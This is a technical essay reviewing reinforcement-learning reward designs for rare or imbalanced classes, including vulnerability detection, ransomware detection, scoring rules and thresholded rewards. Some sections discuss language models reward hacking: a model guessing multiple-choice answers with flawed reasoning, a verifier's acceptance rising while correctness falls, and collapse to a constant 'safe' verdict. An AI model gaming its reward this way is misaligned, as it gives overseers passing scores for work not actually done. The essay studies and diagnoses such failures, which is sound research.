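The weight would have no effect under standard GRPO. All eight attempts in a group concern the same function, so they have the same label weight, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. VULPO leaves out this division, which lets the weight take effect, although Li and colleagues give a different reason for leaving it out, that it distorts the balance between easy and hard questions. It's hard to tell how strong the weight was, because the paper's equations apply it more than once and its pseudocode only once.

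Another weight depends on how many of the eight attempts are correct. It is 1 when half are correct, approaches 3 as correct attempts become rarer, and falls to 0 when all are correct. The table shows the effect of each weight separately, with the detailed reward always in use. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Weights | Correct answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4% | 55.9 |
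| By share of correct attempts | 60.7% | 56.1 |
| By label | 65.7% | 66.2 |
| Both | 68.3% | 70.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the label weight. But even without either weight, the model did not collapse to always answering "safe", since its scores work out to about 52% correct on vulnerable code and 67% on patched code. A likely reason is that the scoring is lenient towards false alarms. On patched code, a "vulnerable" answer counts as wrong only if it names the repaired weakness. If it does so with probability $s$, the threshold without weights is $s/(s+q)$. The two versions of a function are so similar that $s$ may be close to $q$, which would put the threshold near one half. In that case, the label weight may have worked mainly by correcting Qwen3-4B's tendency, present before any training, to answer "safe".

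### Did the model learn to tell the two versions apart?

The next table gives the final results on the test set. The figures for patched code follow from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on patched code | All | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 78% | 53% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training only | 47% | 70% | 58% | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with VULPO | 76% | 61% | 68% | 70.5 |
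| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70% | 68% | 69% | 69.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper's headline 85% improvement in F1 overstates the progress in telling vulnerable code from safe code. F1 doesn't count correct "safe" answers, so a model can increase its score by reporting more vulnerabilities, even if it also produces more false alarms. On balanced data, a model that reported the right weakness in every function, patched or not, would have an F1 of 66.7 and be correct half the time. The share of correct answers is a better measure, and it still rose substantially, from 53% to 68%.

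Li and colleagues measured this more directly in a smaller test. They collected 31 new pairs from 2025 and had each model examine both versions of each pair eight times, for 248 comparisons.

| Answers on the pair | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | VULPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 39 | 35 | 75 |
| Weakness reported in neither version | 136 | 86 | 64 |
| Weakness reported in both versions | 26 | 74 | 71 |
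| Both wrong | 47 | 53 | 38 |

VULPO nearly doubled the number of pairs with two correct answers, so it did more than move the threshold. But the trained model still gave the same verdict on both versions in 135 comparisons (54%), compared with 65% for the untrained model. Part of the change was a shift from missing the weakness in both versions to reporting it in both. The test used few pairs. The same judge model also scored both training and test answers, so some of the gain may come from writing analyses that this judge tends to accept. When the researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand, they found high agreement with their own.

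Pairs like these help detect a model that always gives the same verdict, even when its overall accuracy looks respectable, because such a model can't get both versions right.

### When a better policy exists but training misses it

An agent can also settle on one answer when the reward clearly favors a better policy. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze the simplest case they could construct. The agent sees one of two contexts and chooses between two actions. In context 1, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4, and in context 2 these rewards are swapped. The agent could always earn 0.6 by matching its action to the context.

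The policy has four parameters. Two weights let the choice depend on the context, and two biases favor one action in both contexts alike. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the two numbers that describe the context (0.6 and 0.4, or the reverse), the probability of action 1 is

$$\pi(1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2$$

Chen and colleagues study REINFORCE using gradient flow, which applies the average update in very small steps to remove sampling noise. All parameters start at zero, so the agent chooses actions at random at first. If the contexts are equally common, the biases stay at zero and the agent learns the right action for each context.

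If context 1 appears 80% of the time, most updates make action 1 more likely, and the quickest way to do that is through the biases. This also makes action 1 more likely in context 2, where it's wrong. The two contexts share so much of the policy that an update that raises the log-odds of the right action by 2.52 in one context lowers them by 2.48 in the other. The agent soon chooses action 1 almost everywhere. Its average reward is then 0.56, more than the 0.50 it got by choosing at random but less than the 0.60 it could get.

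In theory, this collapse is temporary. As the agent becomes certain in context 1, its updates from that context shrink and those from context 2 eventually catch up. Chen and colleagues prove that both choices become correct in the limit, although some bias towards action 1 remains.

But escaping the collapse can take extremely long. After 800,000 updates, as many as in the paper's simulations, the equations give a 98% chance of the right action in both contexts if they are equally common. With the 80:20 mix, the chance in context 2 is below 0.1%. By the same equations, at the paper's learning rate, escape takes around 100,000 updates with a 60:40 mix but more than $10^{15}$ with the 80:20 mix, so the collapse at 80:20 is permanent in practice.

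In theory, the preference for the common action can also become permanent. When Chen and colleagues added weight decay, a commonly used small penalty on large parameters, the agent still favored the common action after the parameters had settled. They also varied the mix in steps of 10 percentage points. Policies trained at 70:30 or more uneven mixes strongly favored one action in both contexts, while those trained at 60:40 did not.

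The policy trained on equal contexts gets a penalized score of 0.569 on every test mix. Always choosing action 1 scores at most 0.56 under the 80:20 mix, so the collapsed policy isn't optimal even for the mix it trained on, and training failed to find a better one. At 90:10, though, always choosing action 1 can score almost 0.58, so it beats the balanced policy once the mix is skewed enough.

If an agent has settled on one answer, the designer can train a second agent on a balanced mix of cases, then score both on the original mix with the original reward. If the second agent scores higher, the first failed to learn a better policy. If it scores lower, the constant answer may be optimal, though another policy might still beat both.

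We can't infer from a four-parameter policy how long a language model would stay collapsed. A larger model may separate the contexts more easily, so learning one would interfere less with the other. The mechanism should still apply whenever two kinds of case look similar and one is much more common.

### Guessing the most common option

When there are more than two possible answers, an agent rewarded for accuracy does best by choosing the most probable one. Always giving the same answer on a multiple-choice test is therefore optimal only if the agent's reasoning never makes another option more likely to be correct than the most common one. But a model that reasons badly can still earn some reward by choosing the most common option.

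In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied this loophole with AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles based on the American law school admission test. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 1,000 of these questions and rewarded it for choosing the right option. They then used GPT-5 to assess whether the reasoning behind the answers was sound. By step 30, GPT-5 had classed 78.3% of responses as reward hacking.

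The 78% figure reflects how often the judge found flawed reasoning behind the answer, not how often the model gave the same option. Under the judge's strict instructions, one missed case or unjustified step was enough to fail a response. The failures could therefore include lucky guesses and nearly correct solutions as well as a habit of choosing the most common option. Training may not have caused most of these failures. In a comparison at step 5, 226 of 258 responses were already in the hacking group, although the paper attributes the uneven group sizes to how the dataset was built.

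The model's test accuracy is also evidence against a full collapse. It was 45.6% at the checkpoint where the researchers started their remedy and 44.3% after further training with GRPO. Each question has five options, so a constant answer would be right only about 20% of the time unless the answer key was very uneven. The drop is three of the 230 test questions, too few to show that further training did harm.

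Their remedy is meant to select correct answers with sound reasoning. For each response, a program calculates how the model's parameters would need to change to make that response more likely, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers called a "gradient fingerprint". The program sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct answers from the other cluster.

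| Training after the checkpoint | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| More GRPO | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by fingerprint | 53.5% |

The last two rows differ by 12 questions. This is reasonable evidence that the fingerprints helped select better examples, though one small test set isn't enough to be sure. It is weaker evidence about the habit of choosing the most common option, because the experiment did not separate that habit from other kinds of guessing.

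### Is a constant answer reward hacking?

Li and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for the shortcut towards "safe", and Wang and colleagues use it for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses it more narrowly, for a reward that rises while correctness falls. In one of its GRPO experiments, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

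The code checker's shortcut doesn't fit that description, because the verifier is right to accept "safe" for safe code. In the example with cases at 70% and 30%, switching to a constant "safe" raises the share of fully correct answers from 44% to 50%, exactly in line with the reward. But the share of vulnerabilities that the model correctly identifies falls from 17.5% to zero. This counts as hacking if the designer wanted the model to find vulnerabilities rather than to be right as often as possible. The designer of a security tool surely wanted it to find vulnerabilities, so the broader use of the term seems fair.

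The term "reward hacking" doesn't fit the collapse that Chen and colleagues describe. The reward in that case is the true objective, and the agent earns less than it could, so it hasn't exploited anything. The term would wrongly suggest that the reward needs repair. On AR-LSAT, the verifier checks only the chosen option, so it rewards correct guesses. These come closest to an exploit in the narrow sense, at least if the designer wanted sound reasoning and guesses should therefore have failed.

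## Does reweighting the reward fix the imbalance?

If a constant answer is the best policy under a reward, the designer can change the reward so that another policy is better, usually by giving a larger reward for correct answers on the rare class. This moves the decision threshold, so the agent stops ignoring rare cases, but it gives the agent no better evidence for telling the cases apart. Whether the change helps depends on where the new threshold lies, which designers don't always calculate.

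### A threshold at the base rate

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification* (Lin, Chen and Qi, 2019) introduced DQNimb, an early method that reweights the reward. It treats classification as a sequence of decisions. The agent sees one case, names its class, receives a reward and moves on to the next case in a shuffled list. If the case belongs to the minority class, the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If it belongs to the majority class, the reward is $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

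By the general rule for reward tables, the agent should answer "minority" when the probability is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Lin and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$, from 0.05 to 20 times the imbalance ratio $\rho$, which is the number of minority cases $P$ divided by the number of majority cases $N$. Setting $\lambda$ equal to $\rho$ worked best, and it puts the threshold at

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho} = \frac{P}{P+N}$$

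which is exactly the base rate. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the agent should report any payment that looks even slightly more suspicious than average. Evidence that is twice as common in fraud as in honest payments raises the probability to about 2%, which is enough for a report, although 98% of such reports would be false alarms.

Lin and colleagues' tests favored this choice. They made the training data imbalanced by removing minority cases, but half of their test sets had equal numbers from each class, and even the most uneven had 10% positives. They scored the methods mainly by G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of majority cases classified correctly, which also gives the two classes equal weight. A base-rate threshold maximizes the average of those two shares, so it should also do well on G-mean. For a bank that knows what a missed fraud and a false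 alarm cost, the right $\lambda$ depends on those costs and may be far from $\rho$.

DQNimb had the highest G-mean in 22 of 23 comparisons. The most informative competing method is threshold adjustment, which trains an ordinary network on the imbalanced data and then corrects its threshold using the base rate.

| Training data | Minority share relative to majority | Ordinary network | Threshold adjustment | DQNimb |
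|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 10% | 0.548 | 0.678 | 0.820 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2% | 0.034 | 0.355 | 0.682 |
| Photographs (first CIFAR-10 set) | 4% | 0.869 | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| Photographs (first CIFAR-10 set) | 0.5% | 0.579 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

Moving the threshold after training recovers nearly all of the improvement from reweighting the reward on the photographs, but much less of it on the film reviews. This is probably because the ordinary network had memorized its few positive reviews and gave unreliable probabilities for new ones, so no single threshold would have worked well. The methods also differed in their loss functions, learning rates and stopping rules, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reward.

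Reweighting didn't make up for the missing examples. DQNimb scored 0.864 when trained on balanced reviews, but its score fell to 0.820 with 1,250 positive reviews and to 0.682 with 250, although the reward set the threshold at the base rate each time.

### Ending the episode after a mistake

DQNimb also ends the episode whenever the agent misclassifies a minority case, so the agent loses the rewards from all later cases. This hardly matters at the discount factor Lin and colleagues used, 0.1. With a 1% base rate, an agent that makes no mistakes earns an average of 0.02 per case, so the lost future rewards are worth about 0.002, compared with a difference of 2 between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer on a minority case. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost future rewards would also be worth about 2, and the threshold would fall to half the base rate.

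This rule seems to have almost no effect on the skew in the agent's stored experience, although Lin and colleagues also credit it with reducing that skew. An episode that ends early always ends on a minority case, but the next episode starts from a fresh shuffle in which minority cases are as rare as before. With 50 minority images and 10,000 others, the rule can raise the minority share of the stored cases from 0.498% to at most 0.507%.

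### More than two classes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues, 2022) extended the method. The agent earns $+\lambda_k$ for classifying a case from class $k$ correctly and $-\lambda_k$ for misclassifying it, where $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $1/N_k$ and $N_k$ is the size of the class. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the class with the largest $p_k/N_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ given the evidence. This is the class whose probability has risen most relative to its base rate.

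Suppose three diagnoses have base rates of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the evidence for one patient puts their probabilities at 50%, 35% and 15%. Dividing these probabilities by the base rates gives 0.7, 1.4 and 3, so under the reweighted reward the agent should name the rarest diagnosis, even though it is 85% likely to be wrong. This may be a good way to choose whom to examine further, but it would be a poor way to choose a treatment.

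The main published test had only two classes. Yang and colleagues trained agents to recognize COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, with one positive patient for every 20 negatives, then tested them on patients from four groups of British hospitals. Their method had the best G-mean and F1 in three of the four groups. But before the main comparison, they reset every model's threshold to reach a recall of about 90%. This discarded the threshold that the reward had produced, so the comparison mostly measures how well each model ranks patients. A Q-learning agent with the same reward and a simpler network scored lowest in all four groups, which suggests that the network mattered a great deal. The multi-class test used five intensive care diagnoses, each making up between 8.7% and 33.6% of cases, which is a fairly mild imbalance.

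### A 4:1 penalty for missed ransomware

A designer can also set the rewards by how much harm each mistake can do. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained agents to recognize ransomware from a program's behavior in a sandbox. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, so a missed attack can destroy data, whereas a false alarm usually puts a harmless program in quarantine until someone releases it. *SA-DRL* therefore penalizes a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm.

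Because a wrong answer also forfeits the +1 for a correct one, a miss lowers the reward by 3 in total and a false alarm lowers it by 1.5. The threshold therefore reflects the effective ratio of 2:1 that Ferdous and colleagues calculate, rather than 4:1.

| Reward | Correct | Missed attack | False alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| The asymmetric reward they used | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
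| Same penalties, nothing for correct answers | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

They chose the ratio by judgment. They argue that it points in the right direction and is conservative compared with real costs, citing an average recovery cost of $1.53 million, and that a larger penalty might destabilize training. They didn't test any other ratio, so the experiments can't show whether this one is best.

The data consisted of 1,000 ransomware samples and 1,000 harmless programs. The next table gives the errors for each of the three random seeds for the best type of agent tested, a double deep Q-network with a discount factor of 0.1.

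| Seed | Misses, symmetric | Misses, asymmetric | False alarms, symmetric | False alarms, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 123 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| 456 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 20 | 36 |

The asymmetric reward removed 14 misses and added 16 false alarms, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. A lower threshold should have this effect, and the exchange is good if a miss really is twice as bad as a false alarm. The paper's headline 43% reduction in missed attacks comes from the last seed, which also had the smallest increase in false alarms. Averaged over all four agent types, four discount factors and three seeds, the reduction was 26%.

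Ferdous and colleagues call the extra false alarms negligible, but that depends on the base rate. If one program in 1,000 is ransomware, a detector with their best error rates would produce about nine false alarms for each attack it catches. The base rate also changes what the threshold means. A probability of one third on balanced data means the evidence is half as common in ransomware as in harmless programs. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a program with that evidence has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of being ransomware, and the detector would still flag it. Flagging it makes sense only if a miss is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be true of ransomware but is very different from a 2:1 trade-off. Ferdous and colleagues advise recalibrating the ratio for other mixes of cases.

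### F1 as the reward

Instead of choosing weights, a designer can reward the agent with a measure that already discounts easy negatives, such as F1. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Alse et al., July 2026) used F1 to train a model that decides from a web page's code and screenshots which of 19 design principles the page violates. Examples of violations are a fee hidden in tiny print and a button too small to press. A page had one to three known violations among roughly 10 to 18 scorable principles, so a reward for accuracy would have favored reporting no violations.

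In terms of the counts on a page,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed violations. The table shows what different answers earn on a page with 2 violations among 14 principles.

| Answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0.86 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Finds one violation, no false alarms | 0.93 | 0.67 |
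| Finds both, with one false alarm | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Finds both, no false alarms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the reward from accuracy to F1 moves the best constant answer from flagging nothing to flagging everything. An agent that can't tell the principles apart should flag all 14, because each extra flag raises its average F1.

An agent that can tell them apart should use a threshold equal to half the best F1 it can attain. To see why, note that the denominator equals the number of items flagged plus the number of true violations. Flagging one more item, with probability $p$ of being a violation, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the ratio only if $2p$ is larger than the current F1, so the agent should stop once the next item's probability is below half its score. (The result is exact when F1 covers a large pool of cases, and only approximate when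 it is averaged over small pages like these.)

The threshold therefore never exceeds one half, and it rises as the detector improves. If the best attainable F1 is 0.30, the agent should flag anything above 15%, and if it is 0.84, anything above 42%. With a fixed weight like VULPO's, the threshold instead falls as the model improves.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, with GRPO. On 500 test pages, precision rose from 44% to 94%, recall from 30% to 76%, and F1 from 36% to 84%. The model didn't collapse into flagging everything. It was already selective when training began, so better judgments could probably increase its reward more than extra guesses could.

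It is hard to tell how much the F1 reward contributed, because the trained model was compared only with the untrained one, and not with models trained using an accuracy reward or supervised learning on the same labels. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers, since the share of responses with readable labels rose from 80% to 96%. The results also come from a single run. They may not carry over to faults that people make, because a larger model inserted most of the violations and checked the labels.

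When a page has no violations and the agent correctly flags nothing, F1 is zero divided by zero, so the designer has to choose a value. Every page in this data had at least one violation, but when violations are rare, most pages have none. If the designer sets the value to 1, flagging nothing again scores higher than flagging everything once a fifth of the pages are clean, assuming the other pages resemble the one in the table.

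### Rewarding a stated probability

All these rewards build a threshold into training. A designer can avoid this by having the agent report a probability and letting whoever uses that probability choose the threshold. This requires a proper scoring rule, which is a reward whose expected value is highest when the agent reports the true probability.

The Brier score is the best-known example. If the agent states a probability $r$ and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, the reward is $-(y-r)^2$. When the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

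$$-p\,(1-r)^2 - (1-p)\,r^2$$

and its slope with respect to $r$ is $2(p-r)$, so it is highest at $r = p$. The logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome is also a proper scoring rule.

If a language model chooses its own answer and then states its confidence, it can get the maximum Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, therefore adds 1 to the Brier score when the answer is correct. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

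The same addition doesn't work with the logarithmic score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalties have no limit, so they can outweigh the reward for being right.

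Proper scoring rules remain proper when events are rare, but the signal becomes very small. At a base rate of 1%, always stating 1% earns an average of −0.0099, and always stating 0% earns −0.0100. The useful detector from the first section caught 8 of 10 events with 20 false alarms in 1,000 cases. If it stated 29% for the cases it flagged and 0.2% for the rest, it would earn an average of −0.0077, only about 0.002 more per case than always stating 1%.

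GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a more serious problem. Suppose four rollouts on one payment state 0%, 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Stated probability | Reward if honest | Advantage if honest | Reward if fraudulent | Advantage if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +1.00 | −1.0000 | −1.35 |
| 1% | −0.0001 | +0.71 | −0.9801 | −0.44 |
| 2% | −0.0004 | −0.14 | −0.9604 | +0.45 |
| 3% | −0.0009 | −1.57 | −0.9409 | +1.34 |

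Suppose 99 honest payments and one fraudulent payment look alike, so the correct estimate of the probability of fraud is 1%. If GRPO only subtracts the mean reward, 1% has the highest total advantage. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the single fraud has no more influence than any one honest payment, and 0% has the highest total by a wide margin. The standard deviation is tiny on honest payments and about 60 times larger on the fraudulent one, and the reward depends on that difference to give the rare case its proper weight. A designer who wants calibrated probabilities for rare events should therefore leave the division out.

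Weighting rare cases more heavily also changes the best probability to state. If the Brier score for positive cases counts $w$ times as much, an agent that believes a case is positive with probability $p$ should state $wp/(wp+1-p)$. With a weight of 99, it should state 50% for a payment with a 1% chance of fraud. Anyone who knows the weight can convert the stated number back, and must do so before using it as a probability.

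### BinaryPPO's confidence-scaled reward

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, also use a model's confidence in the reward, but their reward isn't a proper scoring rule. A language model chooses one of two labels, and its reward is

$$r = \kappa \, s \, \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$$

where $\kappa$ is a scaling constant, $s$ is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to its chosen label before the update.

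The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so with a positive $\kappa$ this formula gives wrong answers a higher reward than correct ones. A label chosen with 90% confidence receives −0.11 if it is correct and +0.11 if it is wrong. The paper's overall loss also has sign problems, so the code may well differ from the printed formulas.

Whatever the sign, the reward can't teach the model the true probability. Let $q$ be the true probability of label 1 and $\pi$ the probability the model gives it. The average reward is

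$$\kappa\,(2q-1)\,\bigl[\pi\log\pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi)\bigr]$$

The true probability $q$ appears only in the factor $2q-1$, so the best $\pi$ depends only on whether $q$ is above or below one half. A case with a 1% chance of being positive and one with a 40% chance have the same best response. For rare events, this leaves the agent with the same threshold as plain accuracy.

Across eight tasks, BinaryPPO mostly brought Qwen2.5-3B to accuracies of 95% or more, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning often left it near 50%. But that baseline is suspiciously weak. On film reviews, supervised fine-tuning of the 3-billion-parameter model reached only 55%, whereas the small network that Lin and colleagues trained on balanced reviews had a G-mean of 0.864. On a causal-reasoning task, Qwen reached 95–97% with BinaryPPO but scored exactly 50% on a new validation set for the same task. Gemma 2, the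 other model tested, scored 87% on the new set. Qwen's drop suggests that it had memorized much of the original data.

Removing the entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain, cut Qwen's accuracy on film reviews from 98% to 8%. Pandey and Jin call this a near-collapse caused by unstable learning. A constant answer would score about 50% on balanced reviews, so a score of 8% means the model either told the classes apart and gave the opposite label or often failed to give a valid one. The reward as printed would produce reversed labels, but we would need to check the code to know which explanation is right.

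### Correcting the answers after training

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) proposes another option, which is to leave the model unchanged and correct its output. An 8-billion-parameter language model that hasn't been trained for the task reads a patient's notes and predicts whether an event will happen. A simple classifier then reads the notes and the model's reasoning, estimates whether the prediction is correct, and reverses it if not.

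They argue that this turns a rare-event problem into a more balanced one, because the model is wrong far more often than the event occurs. In their test on cardiac arrests in hospital, the event occurred in 2.3% of stays and the model was wrong in 26%. But the classifier still faces a strong imbalance within each of the model's two conclusions, arrest and no arrest. The published rates imply that the model predicted an arrest for about 460 of the 1,787 test patients and was right for 17 of them. It missed arrests in 23 of the remaining patients, or 1.7%.

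The results are consistent with this. The correction removed about 70 of roughly 440 false alarms, which raised precision from 3.7% to 4.4%. Recall stayed at 42.5%, so the correction found no more arrests overall.

The gain was larger for hospital readmissions, which are much more common, and there was none for financial complaints.

| Task | Base rate | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if everything is flagged |
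|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 2.3% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 22.2% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Complaint leading to payment | 21.5% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last column, which follows from the base rates, makes the improvement for readmissions look much smaller. Bulgakov and Turchin also appear to have picked the best cut-off for the correction on the test set, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

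The paper reports that corrected predictions cut the cost of readmissions by 43%, assuming that preventive care always works and costs 2% as much as a readmission. Under those assumptions, care is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is above 2%. The average risk is 22%, so by the paper's formula, treating everyone would cut costs by 91%. For cardiac arrests, the formula gives savings of about 13% from treating everyone and 23% from using the corrected predictions, so the predictions help there. Because treating every patient the same way can be the right policy, any method for rare events should have to beat both treating everyone and treating no one at the stated costs.

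Correcting for imbalance after training lets the user change the threshold without retraining the model. In DQNimb's comparisons, this adjustment worked almost as well as reweighting on photographs but much worse on film reviews. Its results are limited by the quality of the model's scores.

### Is reinforcement learning needed here?

In most of these detectors, the agent's answer has no effect on which case comes next, so there is arguably nothing sequential to learn. The answer doesn't affect later rewards either, so the best discount factor should be zero. With a discount factor of zero, DQNimb's network only learns to predict the reward for the answer it gave. Since the training data has labels, the designer already knows the reward for both answers, and a supervised classifier with weighted errors could learn from both at once.

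Ferdous and colleagues accept that the prediction doesn't alter the next sample, and they describe reinforcement learning as a way to optimize decisions under a chosen reward. Their results also fit the objection, since higher discount factors generally worsened performance. With the symmetric reward, one type of agent missed 2.6% of attacks at a discount factor of 0.1 and 4.9% at 0.99.

Yang and colleagues reply that an answer does affect what follows, because a mistake on a minority case ends the episode. This effect exists only inside the training software, where it works as an extra penalty for missing a minority case, and the designer could set that penalty directly.

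Some experimental evidence points the other way. The best ransomware agent missed 0.8% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms, while a supervised network that weighted misses five times as heavily missed 2.5% with 1.2% false alarms. The agent was better on both measures, so a different threshold can't explain the gap. However, the researchers chose that agent from many configurations based on its test results, and the two networks had different training procedures. A fairer comparison would train the same network with a weighted supervised loss and the same amount of tuning.

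The objection is much weaker for language models that reason before they answer. Each token affects all the later ones, and there are usually no labels showing what the reasoning should be. Mehta and colleagues had labels for the 19 principles but none for the reasoning that led to them. Their F1 reward scored the whole set of answers together, so it couldn't be split into a separate loss for each token. Reinforcement learning can train the reasoning from that single score. It is also useful when a decision changes what happens next, for example when a fraud team can check only 100 payments a day, so each check leaves fewer for later payments.

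## What does an agent learn when a score is cut off at a threshold?

Many tasks produce a graded score, such as how closely a robot approached its target or how much faster a program runs. Designers often turn this score into pass or fail, giving a reward of 1 for scores above a cut-off and 0 for the rest. This discards information even when the score is accurate.

For a score $r$ between 0 and 1, the average score is the area under a curve of pass rates:

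$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 \Pr(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

An agent rewarded with its raw score $r$ gains from raising $\Pr(r > \tau)$ at any level $\tau$. With a cut-off of 0.7, only $\Pr(r > 0.7)$ counts. The agent earns nothing extra for improving from 0.71 to 0.95, so it has little incentive to improve once it passes reliably. It also earns nothing for improving from 0.2 to 0.69, so a high cut-off can make the reward sparse.

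Suppose an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group for an update, and the table shows how often a group of 16 contains both.

| Cut-off | Attempts that pass | Groups of 16 that give an update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 50% | Almost all |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.13% | 2% |

The best cut-off for learning also rises as the agent improves. If training raises the mean score to 0.8, a cut-off of 0.6 becomes as easy to pass as 0.4 was at the start, and most groups no longer produce an update.

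### Training on overlap

Finding an object in a photograph gives a clean test because a program can score a predicted box exactly. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width, the IoU is $(1-s)/(1+s)$. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, 0.75 a seventh, and 0.9 about a twentieth.

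In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to draw a box around one object in each picture. One version received the IoU between its box and the correct one as its reward. Two others received 1 if the IoU was above a cut-off (0.5 for one version, 0.75 for the other) and 0 otherwise.

The continuous-reward version used the paper's own method, TailRL, which maximizes the average of $\log \Pr(r > \tau)$ over all levels $\tau$. The logarithm gives more weight to levels that the agent rarely reaches. The method divides each slice of the reward scale equally among the attempts in a group that got past it, then subtracts the group's mean. The two cut-off versions used an earlier method, MaxRL, which is the same rule applied to a pass-or-fail reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The table shows the advantages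 that the rule gives to four boxes, including with a cut-off of 0.95, which the experiment did not test.

| IoU of the box | Continuous reward | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.75 | Cut-off 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.03 | +0.08 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.27 | +0.08 | +0.75 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.5 reinforces the loose box at 0.55 as strongly as the good box at 0.90. A cut-off of 0.75 reinforces only the good box, but it penalizes a box at 0.60 as heavily as one at 0.20. A cut-off of 0.95 produces no update.

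After training, Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested all three networks at the same IoU levels. The table gives the approximate share of images on which each network's preferred box exceeded each level.

| Trained on | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous IoU | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Cut-off 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |

The network trained with a cut-off of 0.5 scores as well as the others at that level but almost never draws a tight box. Some of its boxes exceed 0.75, probably because aiming for a margin above the cut-off makes a pass more likely. More attempts per image didn't close the gap at the strict levels, since they can't supply information that the reward leaves out.

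However, training on each cut-off worked as well as training on the continuous reward when results were measured at that same cut-off. A designer who needed an IoU of 0.75 and nothing better could have trained on that cut-off without getting worse results. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 also didn't worsen results at 0.5, so sparse reward wasn't a problem in this range.

In harder tasks, a score cut off at a threshold could leave an agent with little to learn from. In the same paper's maze experiment, the weakest starting policy found a shortest path in only 0.012% of attempts. If only shortest paths had earned a reward, 99.8% of groups of 16 attempts would have given no update. Attempts instead earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal, and TailRL then learned even from poor starting policies. GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt with the average of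 the others, did not learn reliably from them.

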